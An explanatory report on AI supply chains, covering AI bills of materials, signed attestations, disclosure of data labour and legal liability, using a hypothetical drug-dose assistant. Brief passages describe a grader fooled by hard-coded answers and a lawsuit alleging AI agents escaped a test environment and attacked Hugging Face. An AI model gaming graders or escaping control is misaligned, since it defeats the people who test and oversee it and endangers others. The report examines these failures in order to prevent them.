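| System level properties (9) | A language model, a medicines database and a filter, for use in healthcare | Whether anyone tested how the parts work together |
| Models (13) | The original model and its developer, Fernhill's fine-tuning, the type of training, known weaknesses, a hash of the weights | Which environments and grader Fernhill used |
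| Dataset properties (10) | 20,000 ranked answers from Tallis, with two raters for each | Quayside's guideline and time limit, and perhaps its name |
| Infrastructure (2) | Libraries and servers that run DoseHelper | How well Fernhill maintains them |
| Security properties (4) | Encryption, access controls, protection against malicious prompts | Whether the filter stops dangerous advice about medicines |
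| Key performance indicators (2) | Resistance to attack, response time, uptime | How often DoseHelper gets a dose wrong |

Some of the facts in the list are useful for safety. The pharmacy chain would learn that Fernhill had changed the model after its original developer tested it, so the developer's results might no longer apply. If the training data included text generated by another model, the list should describe how Fernhill produced that text. A tester could then use the entry on the model's ancestry to check whether the two models share an ancestor, which would raise the risk of subliminal learning.

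### Labellers, instructions and graders

The G7 elements give only partial information about who did the labelling. The dataset provenance element lists "organizations contributing to the dataset elements" and labelling steps as examples of what to record. A careful author would name both Tallis and Quayside, but someone could name only Tallis, describe the labelling as "two raters per answer" and still appear to have filled in the element.

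The guidance has no element for the instructions that labellers followed, though it gives labelling tools as an example of software that an author might list. Fernhill could therefore follow every recommendation and record the program Quayside's raters used, but leave out their guideline. Nothing in the bill of materials would then show that the guideline lacked a line on children's doses.

Training environments and graders have no element of their own either. Fernhill could describe its method as reinforcement learning and link to a document that names the environments. But a buyer couldn't rely on every list to include the versions of the environments and graders, and a program couldn't search for them. This is a serious gap because a faulty grader can do a lot of harm.

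These omissions fit the purpose of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which was to improve cybersecurity, and the group describes its elements as a minimum that others can extend. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, likewise emphasises faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches. A buyer who wants evidence about a model's behaviour has to ask for more than the minimum elements.

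Fernhill could fill most of the gap with a few extra entries:

- every firm that labelled the data, including subcontractors
- the version and hash of the labelling guideline
- the time allowed per task and how often raters agreed before discussing their answers
- the version of each training environment and grader, with the date and result of its last audit

### How SPDX and CycloneDX describe models

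Extra entries are more useful if every company's software can read them. The two widely used formats for SBOMs are SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

SPDX 3.0 has separate record types for AI models and datasets, and connects them with labelled links such as "trained on" and "tested on". If Tallis discovers that one batch of rankings is bad, Fernhill's software can start from that batch and follow the links to every model trained on it. If the same facts were in text documents, someone would have to read each model's document to find the affected models.

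CycloneDX treats a model or dataset as a component, just like a software library. It can attach a model card that describes the model's task, design, datasets and limitations, and it can record the steps that produced a component. A training run could be one of these steps, with the environments and grader among its inputs.

Both formats also allow custom fields. Fernhill could add one called "guideline version", but the pharmacy chain's software wouldn't recognise it unless the two companies had agreed on its name and meaning. They would also need to agree on what counts as a new version. If Quayside answers raters' questions in a chat channel, those answers can change how people apply the rules while the document's version number stays the same.

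SPDX already goes further than the G7 list by including a field for how far a system can act without human involvement. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group discussed a similar element and recognised its importance, but left it out partly because countries may deal with autonomy through separate safety rules.

### What signed attestations add

A list that was accurate when written can be wrong by the time the product arrives. Attestations help by tying statements to exact files. Tallis could sign a statement that a dataset with hash A came from Quayside under a guideline with hash B. Fernhill's training software could then sign a record that it trained an original model with hash C on dataset A to produce a model with hash D. The pharmacy chain calculates the hash of the model it receives. If the hash is D and the signatures are valid, the chain has the model that the records describe.

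This would catch some unrecorded rework. If an engineer at Fernhill changed the rankings before training, the training software would record a hash other than A, as long as the engineer couldn't also alter the record.

The check is harder when the model runs on its developer's servers. The customer never receives the weights, so it can't calculate their hash and has to trust the developer's statement of which version it ran. A developer can also change a hosted model quickly, which makes an old list misleading. CISA recommends a new list for each release but acknowledges that very frequent updates to online services could overwhelm both developers and customers.

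A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. The supervisor who marked 500 drug-dose answers correct without reading them could have signed a statement that she had checked all 2,000, and every hash would have matched. SolarWinds' real signature on the malicious update gave customers the same false assurance.

Even a false signed statement has some value because it identifies who made the claim, which weakens the excuse that nobody knew who was supposed to do the checking. Signed statements are most convincing when a machine records an event as it happens, as in Ghosh's scheme for training environments, because the record doesn't depend on a tired person who might tick a box without checking. The federal form was weaker evidence because a company used it to describe its own general practices.

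### Would a list have stopped the LiteLLM breach?

Even if each of Mercor's customers had held a current list of the software Mercor used when attackers tampered with the LiteLLM library, the list alone couldn't have prevented the breach. LiteLLM would have looked like any other entry until someone discovered the tampering.

After the first public warning, the customers could have searched their lists and immediately asked Mercor to disconnect the affected machines and change its passwords, without waiting for Mercor to work out whom to tell. If the attackers needed three days to copy the data, warning Mercor on the first day could have saved most of it, but if they needed an hour, the list would only have sped up the cleanup.

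A bill of materials for a customer's model might also have omitted LiteLLM, which was part of Mercor's systems and not necessarily part of any model that its customers trained. The G7 guidance has an element for software used to create or maintain a dataset, but LiteLLM would have appeared there only if Mercor had used it for that purpose and passed the information on. A developer that wants to know about its vendor's other software has to request a separate list.

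A company can prevent some attacks by enforcing a list instead of just keeping it. It could block its computers from installing any library whose hash isn't on an approved list, and its staff could wait a week before approving new releases. That would stop a tampered release if others detected it within the week, but it would also delay urgent security fixes, so staff would need a faster way to approve those. Attestations, which here are signed records from a project's build system, could also help. If a project's releases normally include one and a new release doesn't, a program can block that release before anyone knows it is malicious.

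### Would a list have revealed a flawed grader?

A bill of materials would not have revealed that the sorting task's grader accepted a program with three stored answers. An entry such as "sorting environment 1.2, grader 1.2" identifies the grader but does not describe how it behaves.

The list becomes useful once someone finds the flaw. Suppose a vendor sold the environment to five developers and each used it to train four models. Once one developer reports the flaw, the vendor can notify the other four, and all five can search their records for version 1.2 to identify the 20 models that need tests for cheating. Without version numbers, a developer might know only that it had bought some sorting tasks.

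The developers would then have to retest those models, so their records should also show how much each one trained in the environment. A developer with limited time could retest a model that made 100,000 attempts there before one that made 50.

Listing the grader's latest audit could sometimes prevent the problem. If the entry is empty, or shows that nobody has attacked the grader since a much stronger model came out, a buyer has a reason to test the grader before training. The list still wouldn't show whether the grader was faulty, only that a check was missing.

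### What developers disclose about data labour

Few developers publish even basic facts about their data workers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found widespread and persistent secrecy about data labour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

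Three of the indicators concern data labour. A company gets one point for disclosing its five largest sources of new human-made data, one for the instructions it gave for making the data, and one for the workers' pay, location and protections. IBM earned all three points, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Meta had disclosed its instructions in an earlier edition but no longer did. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for the sources of human-made data behind OpenAI's o3 model.

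These three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. Companies averaged 31 per cent across the 12. IBM scored 100 per cent, AI21 Labs 92, Writer 58, Google and Meta 33 each, Anthropic 25 and OpenAI 8. The group also covers web crawling, licences and synthetic data, so these scores don't measure only openness about workers.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because 55 indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers compiled, so the index partly measures how much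 effort companies put into reporting.

It also measures only disclosure, so a company could earn the point for instructions by publishing a careless guideline but not by writing an excellent one and keeping it secret. In some cases a company can earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. That rule is sensible for a supply chain, because the reader then knows which firm to ask.

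Newer legal disclosures can be just as general. In the public summary of training content that the EU requires, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's text data as a mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and "human-generated text". That phrase could cover both a web page and an answer written by a contractor's employee.

### Secrecy, cost and false comfort

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. Google told Wan and colleagues that disclosing its training data sources could help people poison the data, and that details of its computing and model design could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as its reason for not disclosing information on 27 indicators. A labelling guideline could also show rivals what a developer is trying to improve, or attackers which cases the developer overlooked.

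IBM's perfect score for disclosing the inputs to its model suggests that companies have some choice in how much they disclose. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in scores to how highly each company values transparency. But IBM estimated that one of its models cost only about $10 million in total, and the company sells mainly to businesses that want such information. A company with a far more expensive model may have more to lose from disclosing its inputs.

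A developer can get most of the safety benefit without publishing the list, though. It can give the list to a customer in confidence, or let an independent auditor see the most sensitive entries. It can also publish only the hash of a guideline, so that in a later dispute an auditor can confirm that the guideline the developer produces is the one it used at the time. The US Commerce Department accepted a similar compromise for connected cars. Morgan Lewis reports that the department dropped a plan to make companies file SBOMs after they objected that the information was sensitive. Companies must instead certify that they have investigated their supply chains, and must hand over their records on request.

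The objection about cost is harder to assess, because Vought gives no figures for the burden of the old rules or for their benefits. Much of an AI bill of materials should be cheap to produce, because training software already has to identify the files it uses. Facts about human work cost more to collect. If recording who labelled a dataset, and under what conditions, takes $1,600 of staff time, it adds 8 cents to each of DoseHelper's 20,000 rankings. For a project with 200 rankings, it adds $8 each, which could be more than the cost of the ranking work itself. Small vendors would therefore benefit from a short standard form, and buyers could require the full record only for data that affects safety.

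The most serious drawback may be that a list gives false comfort. Fernhill could complete all 50 elements and sign the list while DoseHelper still gives parents the wrong dose for a child. A pharmacy chain that takes the list as proof of safety, as it might take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, could test less than it would have without the list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a list isn't enough and has to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

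Software buyers can check a bill of materials against public databases of known flaws. No comparable database covers labelling guidelines or graders, so for those entries the pharmacy chain would need people who can write tests based on what the list discloses. For example, if the list links to a guideline that doesn't mention children, a pharmacist can write 50 questions about children's doses in an afternoon and see how DoseHelper answers.

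## Who is legally answerable

If DoseHelper tells a parent to give a three-year-old an adult's dose, courts will decide who has to pay by applying rules about contractors, products and negligence, most of which are much older than AI. A list of DoseHelper's components may help explain the mistake, but it doesn't determine who is liable.

### The contractor rule and its exceptions

English and American courts hold an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, but they do not normally hold a buyer liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. The usual justification is that the contractor decides how to do the job and can include the cost of insurance in its price. A developer that buys rankings from a data vendor is therefore not automatically liable for the vendor's carelessness.

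The buyer is still liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring a contractor it should have known was incompetent, giving bad instructions, or keeping control of part of the work and using that control badly. A developer that supervises its vendor closely may be easier to sue than one that never asks questions, because it has more control over the work.

Some duties can't be delegated. The buyer may hire someone else to do the work, but it is liable if that person is careless, however well it chose them. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the California Supreme Court held her liable because a car's owner can't delegate the duty to keep its brakes in working order.

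The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), after a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson that her education authority had contracted out. The court held that the authority was answerable for any carelessness by the contractor. It limited such duties mainly to cases where a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care, has no control over how the defendant performs its duty, and is harmed by carelessness in the very task the defendant had taken on.

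A hospital can owe its patients a duty of this kind. A patient harmed by the hospital's drug-dose chatbot could argue that giving the right dose was the hospital's own task, no matter who had checked the software. The hospital could answer that the supervisor who skipped 500 answers was testing a product, not treating a patient. Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome would probably depend on how much nurses relied on the chatbot.

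### How the EU's AI Act divides duties

The AI Act mainly regulates what firms do before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, a "provider" is a firm that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Fernhill is therefore DoseHelper's provider, even though it built the assistant on another company's model, and the pharmacy chain is the deployer.

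Most of the duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and safety components of medical devices. These providers must manage risks, keep technical documents and control the quality of their training data, including how people labelled it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants, and so becomes a provider even though it changes no weights. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if its personnel staff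 simply ask a general assistant to summarise applicants' CVs.

The first provider then has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists what this help includes: adequate technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A fine-tuner needs this information. But the first provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms of use might be enough to avoid the duty.

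A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any firm that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models.

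This helps to pass evidence along the chain by contract, but it covers only one step. If DoseHelper is high-risk, Fernhill needs an agreement with Tallis, which sold it the rankings. The article doesn't require one between Tallis and Quayside, and Quayside may be beyond Fernhill's accountability horizon. Fernhill would have to add a flow-down clause itself.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

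Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must give firms that build on a model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. The documentation must include the type and source of the training data and how the provider selected it. Providers of open models are largely exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

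Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the law.

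Few fine-tuners will come near the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and the computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A company would therefore have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. At 500 tokens an example, the runs of 1,600 examples that weakened this model's refusals would use 800,000 tokens, about one six-millionth of that number.

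Computing power is a convenient threshold because it is easy to measure, but it doesn't show much about whether a change is dangerous. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, even a firm that crosses the threshold answers only for its own modification, for example by adding its new data sources to the original provider's documents. The change of purpose in Article 25 is a better trigger for safety because it depends on what people will use the system for.

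Neither trigger works well when a risk comes from several systems together. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores in a routine update that it had planned for in its original safety assessment, so the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. Although nobody has changed the ward system, it now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and all three have a stake in those guidelines.

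### Which dates now apply

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and enforcement of the duties on models |
| 9 December 2026 | Member states' deadline for the revised Product Liability Directive |
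| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged hiring tool for years without having to make the written agreements.

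### Suing over a defective product in the EU

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to injured people, which the revised Product Liability Directive covers. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data can claim from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after release.

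The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer had the component built in and it made the product defective. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. No firm can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

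It is unclear whether labelled data counts as a component. Components can be intangible, but the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. A data vendor would argue that it sold information, or a service that ended before anyone built the model. A claimant would reply that the labels shaped the model's weights and are therefore a component. Until a court decides, it is safer to assume that the directive applies to the makers of the model and the final product, but perhaps not to the firms that labelled the data.

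The rules on evidence may matter more than the definitions. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

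A company with poor records is therefore worse off than before, because it has little evidence to defend itself with. The directive also gives Fernhill a reason to ask Tallis for its guideline now, since a court can only order a defendant to produce evidence it has.

### State law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so most claims depend on state law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These duties do not extend to the developers' vendors. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees who work on serious risks, which would leave out someone in Katya's position.

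Another California law that took effect the same month covers more of the chain. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame. New York's law on advanced models takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

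Courts have also had to decide whether AI companies and their customers can pass responsibility to each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. A vendor in that position can be sued directly, even though the employers made the hiring decisions.

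Product liability could reach further upstream, to companies that supply underlying models. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, which she accused of supplying a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable, but the ruling shows that a claim against such a supplier can survive its first challenge.

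### People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

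The case doesn't directly test the contractor rule, because the complaint says the agents escaped from OpenAI's own research environment. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does". Plaintiffs in California routinely include such placeholders to be able to add people or companies later, so the Does don't show that the state suspects a contractor.

Its main claim could still affect contractors. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. In *City of Modesto v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeal court held that liability for a nuisance depends on whether the defendant created it or helped create it, not on whether the defendant controls the property. If the courts accept that unsafe AI testing can be a nuisance, a state could use the same theory when a vendor leaves a test machine online, as Irregular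 did. It could sue the developer, the vendor or both without first establishing which of them should have checked the connection.

A separate suit by the Florida Attorney General concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and relies on consumer protection law and common law. It also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both states have sued the developer the public knows, which is an easier target than a chain of suppliers. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

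### Kenya's rulings on Meta and Sama's workers

Kenyan courts have gone furthest in letting a contractor's workers sue the client. Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay, working conditions and psychological harm. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that didn't operate in Kenya. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case.

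More than 180 other moderators then sued over their dismissal. In June 2023 the same court issued an interim ruling that treated Meta as their primary employer and Sama as its agent. The judge reasoned that the moderators did Meta's work on Meta's systems and to Meta's standards, and that Meta paid for it through Sama. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in September 2024, which allowed both cases to go to trial.

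These rulings establish that Meta can be sued in Kenya, but not that it owes the workers anything. They also concern employment, so they don't make a developer liable to a user harmed by careless data labelling. But the reasoning could apply to much data work, because clients often supply the software, the instructions and the quality targets. This matters because contractors can fail, as Sama's liquidation shows, and workers who can sue only a bankrupt contractor may never collect what a court awards them.

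### One harm and four firms

Suppose Fernhill launches DoseHelper in January 2027. It had ordered rankings from Tallis without mentioning children, and the guideline Tallis wrote didn't mention them either. Quayside's raters followed the guideline, and the pharmacy chain put the assistant on its website under Fernhill's name. A mother asks how much of a painkiller to give her three-year-old. She follows the answer, and the child suffers liver damage.

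| Firm | Claim in the EU | Claim in a US state |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill, which made DoseHelper | Product liability: prove a defect, the injury and a causal link | Product liability if the court treats the software as a product, or negligence |
| Pharmacy chain | Negligence under national law. Product liability if it fails to identify its supplier when asked | Negligence in choosing or testing DoseHelper. Some states also hold sellers strictly liable |
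| Tallis, the data vendor | Product liability only if labelled data is a component, otherwise negligence | Negligence, if Tallis owed the child a duty of care |
| Quayside, the subcontractor | As for Tallis, but further removed from the product | Negligence, but its raters did what they were told |

The strongest EU claim is against Fernhill. The family would show the court the conversation, the child's weight, the safe dose and the medical records. The family wouldn't have to find out which of the 20,000 rankings were wrong, or even know that Quayside existed, because the defect is in the product's answer. If Fernhill defied a court order to disclose its test results, the court would presume the defect.

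Suing Tallis would be harder because the family would have to connect the rankings to this particular answer, perhaps by having an expert train a similar model on better data. Tallis could then argue that the gap came from Fernhill's instructions. If the pharmacy chain had sold the assistant under its own name, the directive would treat the chain as a manufacturer, and the family could claim from it as easily as from Fernhill.

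The AI Act would add little in January 2027. Even if DoseHelper counted as a high-risk medical device, Article 25 wouldn't apply to it until August 2028. The existing medical device rules could help more, because breaking a rule meant to prevent such errors would trigger the presumption of a defect.

In the United States, Fernhill might first argue that DoseHelper is a service, not a product. If it won that argument, the family would have to prove carelessness, for instance by showing that a competent maker of a medicines assistant would have tested questions about children. The lack of any such test would be strong evidence. American claimants have the advantage that they can usually demand documents and question witnesses before trial, including at firms they haven't sued. The family could use this to get Quayside's guideline.

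In both places, the firm closest to the injured person will probably pay first and then try to recover money from its suppliers. If a court awarded €600,000 and found Tallis 30 per cent responsible, Fernhill could claim €180,000 from Tallis, but it would have to prove what Tallis had done, and Tallis would have to be able to pay. Keeping records of a supplier's work therefore protects the company as well as its users.

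### The case for making the lead firm liable for the whole chain

Some lawyers and campaigners want the lead firm, which organises the chain and sells the result, to be legally answerable for every contractor in it. The main economic argument is that small contractors can't pay for large harms. Suppose a subcontractor can remove a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million harm by spending $4,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the subcontractor has only $50,000 in assets, its own expected loss is $500, so it will skip the precaution. A lead firm liable for the full $1 million would have an expected loss of $10,000, so it would pay the $4,000.

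The rule would also remove the perverse incentive that the retained-control exception gives lead firms to avoid supervising their contractors, because they would be liable either way. And an injured person could sue a company she has heard of without having to trace the chain of contractors.

Lawmakers have already used versions of this rule. Since 2018, California has made main contractors on private building projects liable for wages that subcontractors at any tier fail to pay. The main contractors can demand payroll records from those subcontractors and withhold payment from any that don't provide them. France took a milder approach after Rana Plaza. Its 2017 law requires very large companies to plan how to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries and established suppliers, and makes them liable for damage that a proper plan would have avoided.

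### Objections and replies

The main objection is that the rule punishes firms for what they can't control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, argues that putting the full burden on one party makes that party liable for things it doesn't know about. Unpaid wages are easy to calculate, but a lead firm may have no practical way to discover that a third-tier rater stopped reading the material being rated.

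One reply is that civil liability doesn't have to imply blame. The driver in *Maloney v. Rath* had done nothing wrong, but she was a better person to bear the loss than the stranger she hit. Lead firms also have more control than they sometimes admit, since they set prices and deadlines and can insist on shorter chains of contractors.

This reply works only if liability leads to better precautions. In the example above, suppose the lead firm must spend $2,000 on inspections as well as $4,000 on the precaution. It will gain from spending this $6,000 only if doing so removes more than 60 per cent of the risk. If careless subcontractors can fool the inspectors half the time, the lead firm will save money by paying the occasional claim instead. Victims would still get compensation, but the product would be no safer. Tsoy's model suggests that liability for unpreventable accidents can even reduce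 investment in safety. Blycha and colleagues add that firms may avoid useful AI systems altogether if they can't trace or insure the risk, though they have a reason to stress this problem because they are proposing a technical system for tracing risk.

Another objection is that the rule favours large developers, because start-ups can't afford the same auditors, lawyers and insurance. Lead firms might also buy only from big vendors that can repay them after a claim, so small specialists would lose work even if they were more careful. Lawmakers can reduce this effect. For example, the Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small company whose software it built into its product. This lowers the small company's risk without making the injured person worse off.

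Deciding who the lead firm is poses a further problem. In clothing it is usually the brand, which is also the richest and most powerful company in the chain. In AI the company with its name on the product may be a small one like FoloToy, building on a model from a much larger developer. Making only the toymaker liable would leave an injured child with a claim against a company that might not be able to pay, and would shield the developer that wrote the terms of use.

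A better rule would make the seller of the product liable to the injured person for faults anywhere in the supply chain, and make the developer liable alongside it when the model itself was defective. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this, but it doesn't require firms to carry insurance, so victims of a small seller's own mistakes could still go unpaid. Compulsory insurance for products such as medical assistants and children's toys would help, and it would also give insurers a reason to ask who labelled the data.
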